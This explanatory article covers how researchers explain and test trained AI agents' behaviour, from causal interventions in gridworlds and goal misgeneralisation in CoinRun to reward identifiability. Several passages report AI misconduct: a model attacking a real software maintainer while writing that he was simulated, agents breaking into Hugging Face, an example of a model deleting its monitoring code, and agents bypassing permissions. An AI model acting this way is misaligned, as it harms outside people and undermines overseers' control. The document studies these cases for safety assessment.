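# How people explain what trained AI agents do, and how they test the explanations

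## What it means to explain a trained agent

An AI agent is a trained system that takes actions in an environment, such as a grid of coloured squares, a video game or a company's computer network. At each step the agent receives an observation, such as the squares around it or the output of a command, and takes an action. The action changes the environment, which changes the next observation. The agent's policy is the rule that turns what it has observed into its next action. A rollout is one recorded run of the agent in its environment.

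Nobody writes the policy of a trained agent. In reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error, engineers write a reward instead: a number that the environment returns after each action, higher when the outcome is closer to what they want. The policy sits in a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers, and at first it yields more or less random actions. The training algorithm runs the agent many times over and adjusts the numbers so that actions which led to more reward become more probable. What it tries to raise is usually the average of the discounted return,

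G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁, r₂ and r₃ are the rewards at successive steps and γ is a number a little below 1, which makes distant rewards count for less. No reasons appear anywhere in this formula. A habit that raises G in the training environments will tend to survive there, whether or not it is the habit that the engineers had in mind. They know the architecture of the network, the training algorithm and the data, and still, as Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety*, point out, they generally cannot predict the behaviour that comes out of the interplay.

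Other agents are built from language models, which are networks trained on an enormous body of text to predict what comes next. Developers then train the model further, partly by reinforcement learning, to follow instructions and complete tasks. To turn the model into an agent, they connect it to a program. When the model writes a command in an agreed format, the program carries it out (it searches the web, edits a file or sends an email), adds the result to the text and lets the model continue writing. The agent still has a policy, but its observations are all the text so far and its actions are more text. Because the software draws each piece of text at random from probabilities that the network supplies, the same opening can lead to different actions on different runs, so claims about such agents are usually about how often they do something.

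The transcript, or record, of a language-model agent's run often includes a chain of thought, the reasoning text that the model writes before it acts or answers. The reasons a model gives there for its actions are sometimes wrong, so they have to be tested like any other hypothesis. During a security incident in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5, a model made by Anthropic, attacked a real software maintainer while writing that the maintainer was simulated. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) reports that when investigators changed the setting to plainly identify the maintainer as real and off limits, the model could still attack and still write that the maintainer was simulated.

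### Three things people call an explanation

Imagine an agent in a small simulated orchard with one green apple and one red one. "It took the green apple in 97 of 100 rollouts" describes the agent's behaviour. "It prefers green apples" is a causal claim in everyday concepts. "These units in the network respond to green patches and raise the probability of moving towards them" describes internal computations. People call all three "explanations", but one can be correct when another is wrong or missing. The description of behaviour may be accurate and the causal claim false, if the green apple always happened to be nearer. The causal claim may be true even if nobody knows which units matter. An accurate account of a few units may predict little about the whole agent, because other parts of the network can outweigh them.

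An explanation, in the strict sense that matters for testing, is a claim about what causes an agent's behaviour that also predicts what the agent would do under other conditions. The bare description doesn't meet this standard because it covers only the orchards already seen. An account of the agent's internal computations qualifies if someone can derive predictions about behaviour from it.

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) use nearly the same definition, but restrict it to claims about behaviour and distinguish these from accounts of a model's internals or of the training data that produced the behaviour. In one case, they gave the language model Gemma-3-27B a short script with a function randomNum(max, min), which multiplies a random fraction by the first number, rounds down and adds the second. For the inputs 10 and 2, the possible results run from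 2 to 11, but Gemma misstated the range in 26 of 30 responses, typically as 2 to 9. The model might be bad at this arithmetic, or the names "max" and "min" might mislead it. If the arithmetic were the problem, renaming the parameters should make no difference, but with the names "a" and "b" the error appeared in only 1 of 30 responses.

Words such as "prefers" and "wants" need care. *If we had a misalignment warning shot, would we be able to tell?*, a post on investigating worrying actions by models, treats motivations as simple, easily described factors that help to explain a model's behaviour across many contexts. On that reading, "it prefers green apples" is shorthand for a pattern of choices and implies nothing about feelings. According to the post, the shorthand may fail if one circuit in a network drives an action while another represents a negative judgement of it, because no single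 human-like motive would then explain the action.

A stronger claim is that the agent acts to bring about a particular outcome. Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020) prove in *What Did You Think Would Happen?* that no general method can recover such intended outcomes from a conventional reinforcement-learning agent after training; the engineers have to collect the necessary information during training. The difficulty is clearest in agents that learn to estimate the return G that will follow each possible action. An estimate of 5 might stand for one large reward or several small ones, and the number doesn't show which. An analyst (the person who proposes and tests an explanation) can still find out after training which features of the surroundings the agent's choices depend on. Most tests of explanations are designed to establish this more modest kind of knowledge.

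### Proposing and testing

Analysts of very different agents follow much the same procedure. They explore the behaviour, propose rival explanations, look for a condition under which they predict different behaviour, intervene to create that condition, and revise the explanations. An intervention is a deliberate change to one factor to see whether the behaviour changes. Déletang and colleagues at DeepMind formalised the procedure for agents in simulators. For language-model agents, *Model Incrimination*, a paper on whether a worrying action reflects bad intent, reduces the procedure to reading the chain of thought for hypotheses and then changing the environment to test them.

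In an invented example, an analyst watches 100 rollouts of an agent in an orchard, sees it take the green apple rather than the red one 97 times, and proposes that it prefers green. The analyst then notices that the green apple was always nearer, so "it takes the nearest apple" fits the record equally well. Another thousand rollouts of the same orchard would not help, because both explanations predict the same behavior there. If the analyst swaps the apples' positions so that red is nearer, the first explanation predicts that the agent will take green, while the second predicts that it will take red.

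The agent takes the green apple in 58 of 100 rollouts, which fits neither explanation. The analyst then sorts the rollouts by whether the green apple was within the agent's field of view, which extends five squares. The agent took the green apple in 57 of the 60 rollouts where it was in view, and in one of the 40 where it was not. Perhaps the agent takes a green apple if it can see one and otherwise takes whatever is in sight. But apples out of view are also further away, so distance may be a confounder, a factor that makes two things vary together although neither causes the other. In the next intervention, the analyst holds distance fixed by putting the green apple four squares away, and adds a patch of mist that the agent can walk through but not see through.

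| Condition | "Prefers green" | "Takes the nearest" | "Takes green if in view" | Green taken (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green near, red far | green | green | green | 97 of 100 |
| Red near, green far | green | red | green only when in view | 58 of 100 |
| Red near, green four squares away | green | red | green | 48 of 50 |
| The same, with mist in front of the green apple | green | red | red | 2 of 50 |
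| The same, with mist elsewhere | green | red | green | 47 of 50 |

The last row is a control. Without it, someone could object that the agent just behaves oddly in mist. The surviving explanation is narrower than "it prefers green apples", and more useful, because it predicts what the agent will do in an orchard with hedges or bad light. A test with a green ball, which nobody has tried yet, could still refute it.

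The idea about visibility in this example came from sorting old rollouts, so those rollouts could not also confirm it. A pattern that suggests a hypothesis will always seem to support it. Statisticians call this mistake circular analysis, and it causes trouble in real work too. *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026) measured how 12 features of the environment affect how often language models act without authorisation, and it lists explicit steps against circularity among its improvements in method.

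The other difficulty is knowing what an intervention has changed. Mist in a simulated orchard is a clean manipulation, but deleting a sentence from a language model's instructions removes a fact, a tone and perhaps a hint about what the user wants. In *Why did my model do that?*, Aditya and Gerson found that carefully changing prompts and environments was by far their most effective way to verify a hypothesis, but they name this uncertainty as the main caveat. Real cases also have no known correct explanation to check against, so *Model Incrimination* takes agreement between independent experiments as its standard of evidence. That is sensible, though experiments that share a flaw can agree on a wrong explanation.

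The orchard analyst used only black-box study, which is limited to an agent's inputs and outputs. White-box study also reads or alters the activity in the network's intervening layers. *Towards Integrated Alignment* (2025) distinguishes the two by access to that activity. An analyst with white-box access could suppress the units that respond to green and see whether the agent loses its preference. This test follows the same procedure as the orchard analyst's, but intervenes inside the network rather than on its inputs.

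### Who proposes and who checks

A person or a machine can propose the explanation, and either can check it, which gives four combinations. A person does both in the orchard example.

A person can propose explanations and leave the testing to software, though it is common to automate only part of the test. Aditya and Gerson listed possible motives for an agent that added warnings to an investor email, and they designed the altered prompts themselves. Another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, then judged whether the agent had blown the whistle in each run.

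AI models can also propose explanations for people to check. In July 2026, agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models. Researchers from the nonprofit METR then used AI models to help analyse what the agents had done. According to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, METR's chief scientist, Hjalmar Wijk, said that the agents' own reasoning often swayed this analysis, which he called "very credulous". People need to check such explanations because a model that reads a transcript may repeat the justifications in it.

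In the remaining combination, machines do both, as in the system that produced the Gemma result. One language model flags unexpected behaviour in a target model, an investigating agent runs 5 to 15 experiments with edited prompts, and a separate judge scores how well the experiments support the explanation. Karvonen and colleagues estimate that a complete investigation costs roughly one to two dollars. They rely on the measured outcome of each edit and do not treat the written explanations as ground truth, because many are probably partly wrong.

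In automated interpretability, software, usually another AI model, proposes or scores the explanations. These methods are often applied to a network's internals. For instance, a sparse autoencoder splits a network's internal activity into many features, each active on few inputs, and a language model then labels each feature. In human-led explanation, the main subject here, a person proposes the explanations, checks them, or does both. Fully automatic explanation serves as the comparison.

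### What a safety assessor wants to know

An explanation of an agent's behaviour is worth having if it changes a safety assessor's judgement of whether the agent is safe enough for some use. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* gives the example of a model that deletes the code which monitors its actions. The same deletion could have been a mistake or deliberate subversion. If the model was confused and deleted the code to make a program run faster, a simple filter that blocks destructive commands until a user approves them should be enough. If it was deliberately subverting the monitoring, it will find a way round the filter, and the developer needs stronger and more expensive protection. *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, reports the same point as a standing criticism of tests that search for bad behaviour: much of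 what they find is compatible with a benign explanation.

Someone assessing a trained agent wants to know what else the cause of its behaviour would produce, including whether the agent would go further if it had the chance and whether the behaviour reflects a stable disposition or vanishes when someone rewords the instructions. On 28 July 2026 METR published an outline of what outside investigators should establish after an incident. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, the list includes whether the agent took steps to deceive people, whether it would have done something worse under other circumstances, whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour, and whether the developer's planned remedy addresses the cause. The item about training runs concerns how the agent came to have its policy, which experiments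 on the finished agent cannot settle alone. METR therefore asks for access to training data as well as to the models.

Developers often answer such questions by saying what a model believed, for instance that it thought bypassing its permissions was legitimate. In a blog post on their study, Karvonen and colleagues note that such a statement is reassuring because it suggests the model would not have bypassed its permissions if it had thought doing so was illegitimate. A developer can try to test this prediction by making the prohibition unmistakable and running the agent again. Until someone does, the explanation is only a plausible account of one run. The answer may also have several parts. In its assessment of cybersecurity incidents that involved its own models, Anthropic could not identify a single root cause.

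## Experiments on agents in simulators

Interventions are easy in a simulator because the analyst controls the agent's surroundings, including chance events. Déletang and colleagues worked through six examples in gridworlds, small rooms of squares in which an agent moves up, down, left or right and pushes, collects or walks over objects. Each example involves a question that observation alone could not answer. The study is black-box, and the analyst doesn't know how the agent was trained but has other trained agents for comparison.

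### Rewinding a rollout

Every rollout in their simulator is exactly repeatable. Déletang and colleagues achieve this by moving all the randomness into a single number, the random seed ω, and writing everything else as fixed functions:

wₜ = W(wₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, ω)  and  oₜ = O(wₜ, ω)

mₜ = M(mₜ₋₁, oₜ, ω)  and  aₜ = A(mₜ, ω)

At step t, wₜ is the state of the world, oₜ the observation, mₜ the agent's memory and aₜ its action. The same seed always produces the same rollout, so an analyst can rewind to the second step, put a tile of lava beside the agent and let the run continue. The original and altered runs have the same seed and the same history up to that step, so any later difference between them is due to the lava. Changing the seed instead produces a new rollout.

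Some of these changes create situations that would never arise on their own, such as lava suddenly appearing. Records of the agent's ordinary behavior don't include these situations, so the analyst has to collect new rollouts that start from the altered state.

### Watching, intervening and imagining

Thousands of rollouts are too much to reason about directly, so the analyst reduces each one to a few variables, such as where the reward lay and which way the agent turned. A structural causal model then gives every variable an equation that computes it from its direct causes and a random term. If X can affect Y, and both can affect Z, the model is:

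X = f₁(U₁)

Y = f₂(X, U₂)

Z = f₃(X, Y, U₃)

The U terms stand for everything the model leaves out. In the equations, a change in X can change Y, but not the reverse.

An analyst can ask three kinds of question about such a model. An association question, written P(Z = z | Y = y), is how often Z equals z among the rollouts in which Y equals y. An intervention question, written P(Z = z | do(Y = y)), is how often Z equals z when the analyst sets Y to y. The do-operator replaces the equation for Y with the constant y and leaves the other equations alone, so Y no longer depends on its usual causes. For example, rain is more probable when a barometer reads low, but pushing the needle down does not make rain more probable.

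In a counterfactual question, the analyst asks what Z would have been in a past case if Y had been y instead of its actual value, y′. To answer it, the analyst infers the hidden U terms from what actually happened, sets Y to y, and recomputes Z with the same U terms. Déletang and colleagues take this hierarchy of association, intervention and counterfactual from the computer scientist Judea Pearl.

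In their workflow, once exploration has suggested rival hypotheses, the analyst writes down a causal model that contains them all, estimates its unknown probabilities from rollouts and queries it. Where possible, the analyst then checks the answers in the simulator. The estimates start from a flat prior, which amounts to adding one imaginary case to each possible outcome. An agent that went left in 250 of 250 rollouts would get an estimate of 251/252, or 0.996. Figures just below 1 in the results can therefore describe an agent that never erred.

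### Grass and sand

In the grass-sand environment, an agent walks up a T-shaped maze and turns left or right to collect a reward pill. The floor is either grass or sand, and each type is paired with one side for the pill. Déletang and colleagues trained agent A only on the two mazes that follow this pairing, and agent B on all four combinations of floor and side. An analyst who sees both agents collect the pill wants to know whether each one heads for the pill itself or chooses a side based on the floor.

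| Probability that the agent goes | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| left, when the pill happens to lie on the left | 0.996 | 0.996 |
| right, when the pill happens to lie on the right | 0.987 | 0.996 |
| left, when the analyst puts the pill on the left | 0.536 | 0.996 |
| right, when the analyst puts the pill on the right | 0.473 | 0.996 |
| to one particular side, when the analyst sets one floor | 0.996 | 0.515 |
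| to the opposite side, when the analyst sets the other floor | 0.987 | 0.497 |

The agents look alike when the analyst only watches, but experiments show that agent A follows the floor. Moving the pill leaves agent A's success rate near chance and doesn't change agent B's. Setting the floor determines which side agent A takes, while agent B's choice of side stays near chance.

The calculation behind the table shows why watching could not have revealed this. Write T for the side the agent takes, R for the side with the pill and F for the floor. For an analyst who only watches,

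P(T = left | R = left) = Σ P(T = left | F = f, R = left) × P(F = f | R = left)

where the sum runs over the two floors. When the pill lies on the left, the floor is always of one type, so that floor gets a weight of 1 and the other a weight of 0. For an analyst who places the pill, the adjustment formula applies instead:

P(T = left | do(R = left)) = Σ P(T = left | F = f, R = left) × P(F = f)

Only the weights have changed. Each floor is now weighted by its overall frequency, which is about one half. Half of the answer therefore depends on what the agent does when the pill is on the left and the floor is the "wrong" one, a maze that never occurs unless somebody builds it. With no data and a flat prior, the missing probability would stay at 0.5, and the formula would return about 0.75 for both agents. We would learn nothing about the agents from that number, because it would result from the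 analyst's ignorance.

Moving the pill produces the missing rollouts. Agent B goes left in them, so its total is half of nearly 1 plus half of nearly 1, which is nearly 1. Agent A mostly goes right, which brings its total to about 0.5 (half of nearly 1 plus half of nearly 0).

### Memory, generalisation and a closed gate

Another T-shaped maze tests whether an agent remembers. A tile of grass or sand at the start shows which side holds the reward, and the agent, which sees only one tile around its body, must use this cue to choose a side at the far end of a wide corridor. Déletang and colleagues compared an agent with internal memory to one without. Both reached the correct side with a probability of at least 0.977. The analyst suspected that the agent without memory was using its position to keep track of the cue, by moving to one wall on seeing it and later following that wall. When the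 analyst pushed the agents to the opposite wall midway, the agent with memory still reached the correct side with a probability of 0.996, but the agent without memory did so with a probability of 0.107 after one cue and 0.004 after the other.

The pick-up environment is used to test generalisation. The trainers placed the reward anywhere in a square room for one agent and only in the southern quadrant for the other. Both agents almost always succeed when the reward is in the south. When the analyst moves it around the room, the broadly trained agent's success rate stays above 0.98 everywhere, but the other's falls from 0.986 in the south to 0.711 in the west, 0.507 in the east and 0.230 in the north. Déletang and colleagues interpret this as a decline with distance from the training area, though distance alone doesn't explain the gap between west and east. They advise testing each region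 separately because an average over the whole room would have hidden the pattern.

Sometimes an analyst cannot run the agent again and has only one recorded rollout. In the gated-room environment, two identical rooms each hold a red and a green reward, and one gate opens at random. An unknown agent goes through the open gate and takes the red reward, and the analyst wants to know whether it would also have taken red if the other gate had opened. Déletang and colleagues trained one agent to collect red and another to collect green. They treated both types as equally probable beforehand and concluded from the single rollout that the unknown agent was the red type with probability 0.996. A red-type agent also takes red with a probability of about 0.996, so the counterfactual probability of taking red is 0.996 × 0.996 plus a negligible term for the green type, or 0.992.

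That certainty comes largely from the assumption that only two types of agent exist. If some agents took whichever reward was nearer, seeing an agent take one red pill would be much weaker evidence of what it would do in the other room. Déletang and colleagues accept that such a claim makes sense only relative to a known population of agents, and that nobody can verify it by experiment.

### Leader and imitator

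Two agents, blue and red, stand in a corridor and step left or right at the same moment. One leads by choosing at random, and the other tries to match it but fails about 10% of the time. Whichever agent leads, an observer sees the two move together nine times in ten, equally often to the left and to the right. Because they move simultaneously, the observer cannot use timing to identify the leader either. The probability that blue leads therefore stays at its initial value of 0.5, however long the observer watches.

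The analyst now forces red to step left. If blue is the leader, it takes no notice of red and still goes left half the time. If red is the leader, blue imitates it and goes left 90% of the time. Suppose that blue goes left. Bayes' rule, which weighs each hypothesis by how well it predicted the outcome, gives

P(blue leads) = (0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.357

and if blue goes right,

P(blue leads) = (0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.833

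Déletang and colleagues report 0.361 and 0.823, which they estimated from 1,000 rollouts. They describe the imitator as "sampling a random action" 10% of the time, which is slightly ambiguous because some random actions could match by luck. If half of them did, the mismatch rate would be 5% and the second figure would be 0.909, so their figures fit a true mismatch rate of 10%.

A single push is weak evidence because 0.357 is close to 0.5, but the analyst can repeat the push. If blue copies red on ten forced steps in a row, the probability that blue leads drops below 0.3%.

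### Key and door

The last environment has a reward behind a door, which may be open or closed, and a key that opens the door. Agent A, trained with both open and closed doors, appears to fetch the key only when the door is closed. Agent B, trained only with closed doors, always fetches the key. Both agents nearly always get the reward. The analyst wants to know whether the state of the door affects the reward through the agent's decision to take the key, a path Déletang and colleagues write as D → K → R.

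Agent A's reward depends on the key, but simple counts don't show this. The probability of reward is 0.974 in rollouts with the key and 0.989 in rollouts without it, because agent A leaves the key behind mainly when the door is open. When the analyst decides whether the agent gets the key, the probability of reward is 0.979 with it and 0.497 without it. When the analyst then sets the door, agent A takes the key with a probability of 0.998 if the door is closed and 0.513 if it is open, whereas agent B takes it with probabilities of 0.998 and 0.996.

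To measure the whole path, the analyst chains the two links together:

f(D) = P(R | do(key)) × P(key | do(D)) + P(R | do(no key)) × P(no key | do(D))

For agent A this gives

f(closed) = 0.979 × 0.998 + 0.497 × 0.002 = 0.978

f(open) = 0.979 × 0.513 + 0.497 × 0.487 = 0.744

The difference, about 0.234, is the effect of the door on the reward through the key. For agent B, the same calculation gives 0.992 and 0.991, a difference of almost zero, because the door's state hardly changes what agent B does about the key.

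When the door is open, agent A gets the reward with a probability of 0.995. The figure of 0.744 is the probability for a hypothetical agent that takes the key as rarely as agent A does at open doors, but meets open and closed doors in the usual mixture. This calculation separates the door's effect through the agent's choice to take the key from the direct advantage of an open door. An assessor needs that separation if they care how a decision came about, for example because some grounds for it would be unfair.

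### Ingenuity, labour and missing error bars

Déletang and colleagues say the main difficulty is finding good hypotheses and experiments, which takes ingenuity and can take a lot of work. The floor is easy to notice in the grass-sand maze, but in a richer environment the confounder may be something no analyst thinks to vary. Intervening on the pill would then show that the agent isn't following it, but would not show what the agent follows instead. They could not say how to automate the process to scale it up. An advantage of their method is that people can understand the explanations, because people chose the concepts in them.

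They also report estimates without confidence intervals and warn that this could lead analysts to underestimate how often an agent fails. The omission matters little for the large contrasts in the six cases. With 1,000 rollouts, the standard error of a probability near one half is about 0.016, far smaller than agent A's drop from 0.996 to 0.536. The omission matters more for rare failures, because a fault that occurs on average once in 2,000 rollouts has about a 61% chance of not appearing in 1,000.

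These experiments are also limited because the team that tested each pair of agents had trained them to differ, and therefore knew what to look for. The cases show that a well-chosen experiment can detect a known difference, but not how often an analyst would find an unsuspected one.

### The moved coin

The best-known surprise of this kind comes from CoinRun, a simple video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level, avoids obstacles and monsters, and is rewarded only for reaching a coin. For *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 computer-generated levels in which the coin always lay at the far right, next to a wall. The levels varied too much for the agents to succeed by memorising a few routes. When the researchers then put the coin in random accessible places, the agents still handled the obstacles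 well but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

This is an example of goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in new conditions but pursues a different goal from the one intended. Getting the coin and going right had earned the same reward in every training level. Langosco and colleagues contrast goal misgeneralisation with a failure of capability, in which the agent fails to act competently. An incompetent agent can cause accidents, but an agent that competently pursues the wrong goal can cause much worse outcomes.

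They also propose a formal test for telling the two apart. For a rollout τ, compute

p(τ | agent) = Σ p(τ | R) × η(R)  and  p(τ | device) = Σ p(τ | d) × η(d)

The left-hand sum runs over possible rewards R that the system might be pursuing, and the right-hand sum runs over fixed rules d that map each observation to a reaction; η is the prior probability of each. A system shows goal misgeneralisation if it earns little of the intended reward but its rollouts are more probable under the agent account than under the fixed rules. In a gridworld with scripted rollouts, the calculation gave a probability of 0.9999 that walking straight to the goal's former location was goal-directed, and 0.0674 for mostly random wandering. The researchers acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments and that good priors over goals are hard to define. In CoinRun, the judgement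 that the agent "goes right" is based on watching it and on further experiments.

In *CoinRun* (2023), Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues repeated the experiment and tested a standard agent on 50,000 new levels with a moved coin. The agent got the coin in 59.13% of them. A crude program that jumps and walks to the right at random got it in 55.50%, because the coin often lies on the way. Armstrong and colleagues think it plausible that the trained agent's extra 3.63 percentage points come from its skill at avoiding monsters and lava. They also describe a level in which the agent jumps against the right-hand wall indefinitely with the coin in view behind it.

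Langosco and colleagues calculated how often an agent that treated the coin as invisible would hit it by accident. This is a better comparison than a cruder player, which differs from the trained agent in skill as well as in any interest in coins. Even agents trained only with the coin on the far right missed it somewhat less often than such an agent would. So "it goes right" explains most of the behaviour, but a visible coin seems to have had a small effect on the agent's path. Armstrong and colleagues point out that the percentages from the two papers are not comparable, because the papers scored the game differently.

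Another possible explanation to rival "it goes right" was that the agent was heading for the tall wall that always stood beside the coin in training. Either would have produced the same behavior there. To tell them apart, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. An agent seeking the wall should stop there or come back to it, but in all 114 cases in which the agent reached the wall, it continued through to the right. The part of the agent's network that estimates future reward gave its highest value just before the wall, so even examining the network's internals could have suggested the wrong explanation.

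When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in only 2% of the training levels, goal misgeneralisation became much rarer, and more randomisation reduced it further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the basic result but varied the range of coin positions instead. An agent trained with coins spread evenly over the rightmost 20% of the level learned to collect coins anywhere. Because varying the coin's position reduced or removed the error, these experiments also support the explanation that agents learned the wrong goal because the coin was always at the far right during training.

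Slightly varying the training environment doesn't always correct an agent's behavior. Langosco and colleagues trained agents to play a mouse looking for cheese in a maze. The cheese was always in the top right corner during training, and the agents later went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. The researchers then trained agents with the cheese placed at varying points in a region around the corner, and made the region larger. The agents still relied on the location until the region was quite large.

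Armstrong and colleagues tried to repair the goal after training. Their method, ACE, lets the agent explore 50 of the altered levels without reward and derives two candidate goals that both fit the training data. A person picks the correct goal by comparing two pictures, and the agent trains further on it. The agent then got the coin in 71.70% of levels. ACE is a proprietary product of their company, Aligned AI, so other researchers cannot easily check that figure.

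### Predicting the wrong goal in advance

It is easier to explain a wrong goal after an agent has learned it than to predict which one it will learn. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then had it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the yellow gem in 89% of 102 cases, which suggests that colour influences such agents more than shape does.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found the opposite tendency in a much larger experiment, where shape generally guided agents more than colour did. They trained 108 small maze agents to reach objects such as a red cross or a black diamond. Twelve of the agents learned one goal, and the other 96 learned two in sequence. They then put each agent in mazes with two objects, running 100 episodes for each of the 276 possible pairs. Both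 experiments used broadly similar networks, so a rule such as "agents generalise by colour" evidently depends on details of the objects and the training.

Within a single agent, however, the choices were orderly. Brown and Young gave every object a score for each agent and assumed that

P(A rather than B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score(A) − score(B)))

They fitted the scores on three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict which object the agent would reach more often in each remaining pair. The predictions were right 89.73% of the time, against 50% for guessing. The training did not require this consistency, because no agent was ever rewarded for choosing between the objects in these pairs.

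The scores also depended on the agents' training histories. Features of the first goal kept their value after training on the second, even when the second goal didn't share them. If the two goals shared a feature, its value grew and the second goal's new feature gained less than it otherwise would have. Swapping the order of the two stages could therefore produce an agent with different preferences. Brown and Young predict an agent's choices by representing it with a few numbers and simulating how the search for reward would raise or lower them during each stage. They report strong accuracy, including for types of training that were new to the method. An analyst with the training history can propose better hypotheses than one who has only the finished agent, at least for small agents in mazes.

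### The same tests on larger agents

Tests of robot-control models closely parallel the moved-coin experiment. A vision-language-action model takes in camera images and a written instruction and outputs the movements of a robot arm. On LIBERO, a standard set of simulated household tasks, leading models succeed more than 90% of the time. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) changed the objects, their starting positions, the instructions and the surroundings. Performance nearly collapsed when objects moved or the task changed slightly, even when the new task consisted of parts that had appeared in training.

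Such a collapse doesn't by itself show that the arm has a wrong goal, since it may just be flailing. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) used a more informative design. The experimenters moved a bowl, a packet of cream cheese and a wine bottle to six new positions each and left the old places empty, so an arm that had learned a place rather than an object would reach for the empty spot. The paper concludes that shortcuts from the instruction override what the model sees.

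*RageVLA* (2026) presents a robot model that copes well with moved objects, and tests whether it does so by replaying memorised movements that happen to suit the test layouts. The developers altered one input to the part of the model that chooses actions and left everything else unchanged, including the camera images. A model that replayed memorised movements should have performed as before. Instead, success fell from 0.965 to 0.215 in the original layouts and from 0.965 to 0.03 in layouts with swapped objects. The developers conclude that the model computes its actions from its list of objects. The drop is evidence against pure replay, but a corrupted input can also cause a large drop by disrupting the model more generally. *RageVLA* also warns that average scores can mislead, because some LIBERO-PRO changes leave both layout and task as they were, and models that merely replay their training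 still score highly on those.

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, gave GPT-OSS-20B, an open language model from OpenAI, a text map of a grid and asked it to reach a goal square one step at a time. The model took steps that were not on a shortest path more often when the grid was larger or had more walls. A model that is pursuing the goal can still make such mistakes because it is bad at mazes, so the researchers also changed the grids in ways that kept the difficulty the same. They reflected, rotated and transposed the grids and swapped start and goal, and found no statistically significant difference in behaviour. This counts against explanations such as "it tends to go right", although the test could have missed a small bias.

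Arghal and colleagues then added a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. When they removed the door, making the key useless, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wasted moves were towards the key. In another grid with two equally short routes, the model took the one with a useless key 67.3% of the time. Its success rate there was 71.4%, compared with 75.5% in the same grid without the key, but that difference could easily be chance with 100 pairs of runs.

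This recalls agent B in the key-door environment, which fetched the key whether or not it needed it. Agent B developed that habit because its trainers showed it only closed doors. For the language model, Arghal and colleagues can only conjecture that it learned to associate keys with progress from the many descriptions of games in its training data. Testing that would require retraining the model on different data, or at least replacing the key with an equally conspicuous object that has no such association.

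Outside mazes, an analyst often suspects that many factors influence an agent at once. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) reports randomised trials of AI agents shopping in a mock online store. For each type of product, the researchers generated 500 versions of a page with eight items. They shuffled the positions, assigned labels such as "Sponsored" and "Overall Pick" at random, and varied prices, ratings and numbers of reviews. In a real shop, better products tend to have better ratings and positions, so sales records can't separate the effects of quality, rating and position. Random assignment removes these correlations for every factor in the same experiment. The researchers kept the changes large enough to affect the agents' choices but small enough to keep the range of products recognisable, so the estimated effects apply to ordinary variation within such a shop, not to prices or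 ratings far outside it.

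## Why behaviour alone leaves several explanations standing

An experiment can rule out one explanation and leave others that no experiment of the same kind could rule out. For explanations based on goals, causes and internal mechanisms, researchers have worked out how many can remain, sometimes even with unlimited data. Each result depends on assumptions, and an analyst can often rule out more explanations by finding a case where one of those assumptions doesn't hold.

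### Many rewards fit one policy

Inverse reinforcement learning starts with an agent's behaviour and looks for a reward that the behaviour maximises. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, characterised the set of all rewards for which a given policy is optimal. That set always includes the reward that is zero everywhere, since every policy then earns the same total. Analysts use rules of thumb to exclude such answers. One rule, which Martin describes in a university lecture, favours rewards under which the best action beats the second best by a wide margin. The rule narrows the choice, but it provides no evidence that the agent was pursuing the selected reward.

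In an invented example, an agent can cross a river by a bridge or by stepping stones. During training, half of the crossings on the stones leave the agent dry and half leave it wet. Two possible rewards are:

| | Bridge | Stones, dry | Stones, wet | Stones, average in training | Stones, average in a flood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward A | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Reward B | 0.5 | 3 | −1 | 1 | −0.6 |

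Under either reward, the stones are worth 1 on average in training and the bridge 0.5, so the best policy is always to take the stones. An analyst therefore couldn't learn which reward the agent is pursuing by watching it cross in training, however many crossings they watched. Then the river floods, which never happened in training, and the agent gets wet on nine in ten crossings by the stones. Under reward B, the stones are now worth 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × (−1) = −0.6 on average. An agent that plans well for reward A stays on the stones, and one that plans well for reward B switches to the bridge.

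Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues prove a general version of this in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022). Rewards A and B differ only in how they divide the same average between the possible outcomes of an action. Even an analyst who knew the exact expected return after every action in training could not determine that division. If the odds of the outcomes change in a new environment, then whatever average values we choose for the affected actions, some reward that fits the training data produces them. This result requires that rewards can depend on how an action turns out, as they do in the river example.

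Some ambiguity is harmless. Pick any number Φ(s) for each state s, with zero for states that end the rollout, and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each step from s to s′. Over a whole rollout, the discounted additions come to

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + … = −Φ(s₀)

All the terms cancel except the one for the starting state, which the agent's later actions cannot change. The two rewards therefore rank policies identically in every environment, so it does no harm if an analyst cannot tell them apart. Skalse and colleagues advise comparing how ambiguous the evidence is with how much ambiguity the intended use can tolerate.

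An agent that makes mistakes can reveal more about its reward than a perfect one. Perfect choices show only which action is best. If an agent errs more often when two actions are close in value, and the analyst knows the formula that links the two, the error rates also show how much better the best action is. Brown and Young relied on such a formula when they scored objects in mazes. If the formula is wrong, these estimates can be wrong too, and Skalse and colleagues note that real behaviour is unlikely to match such assumptions perfectly.

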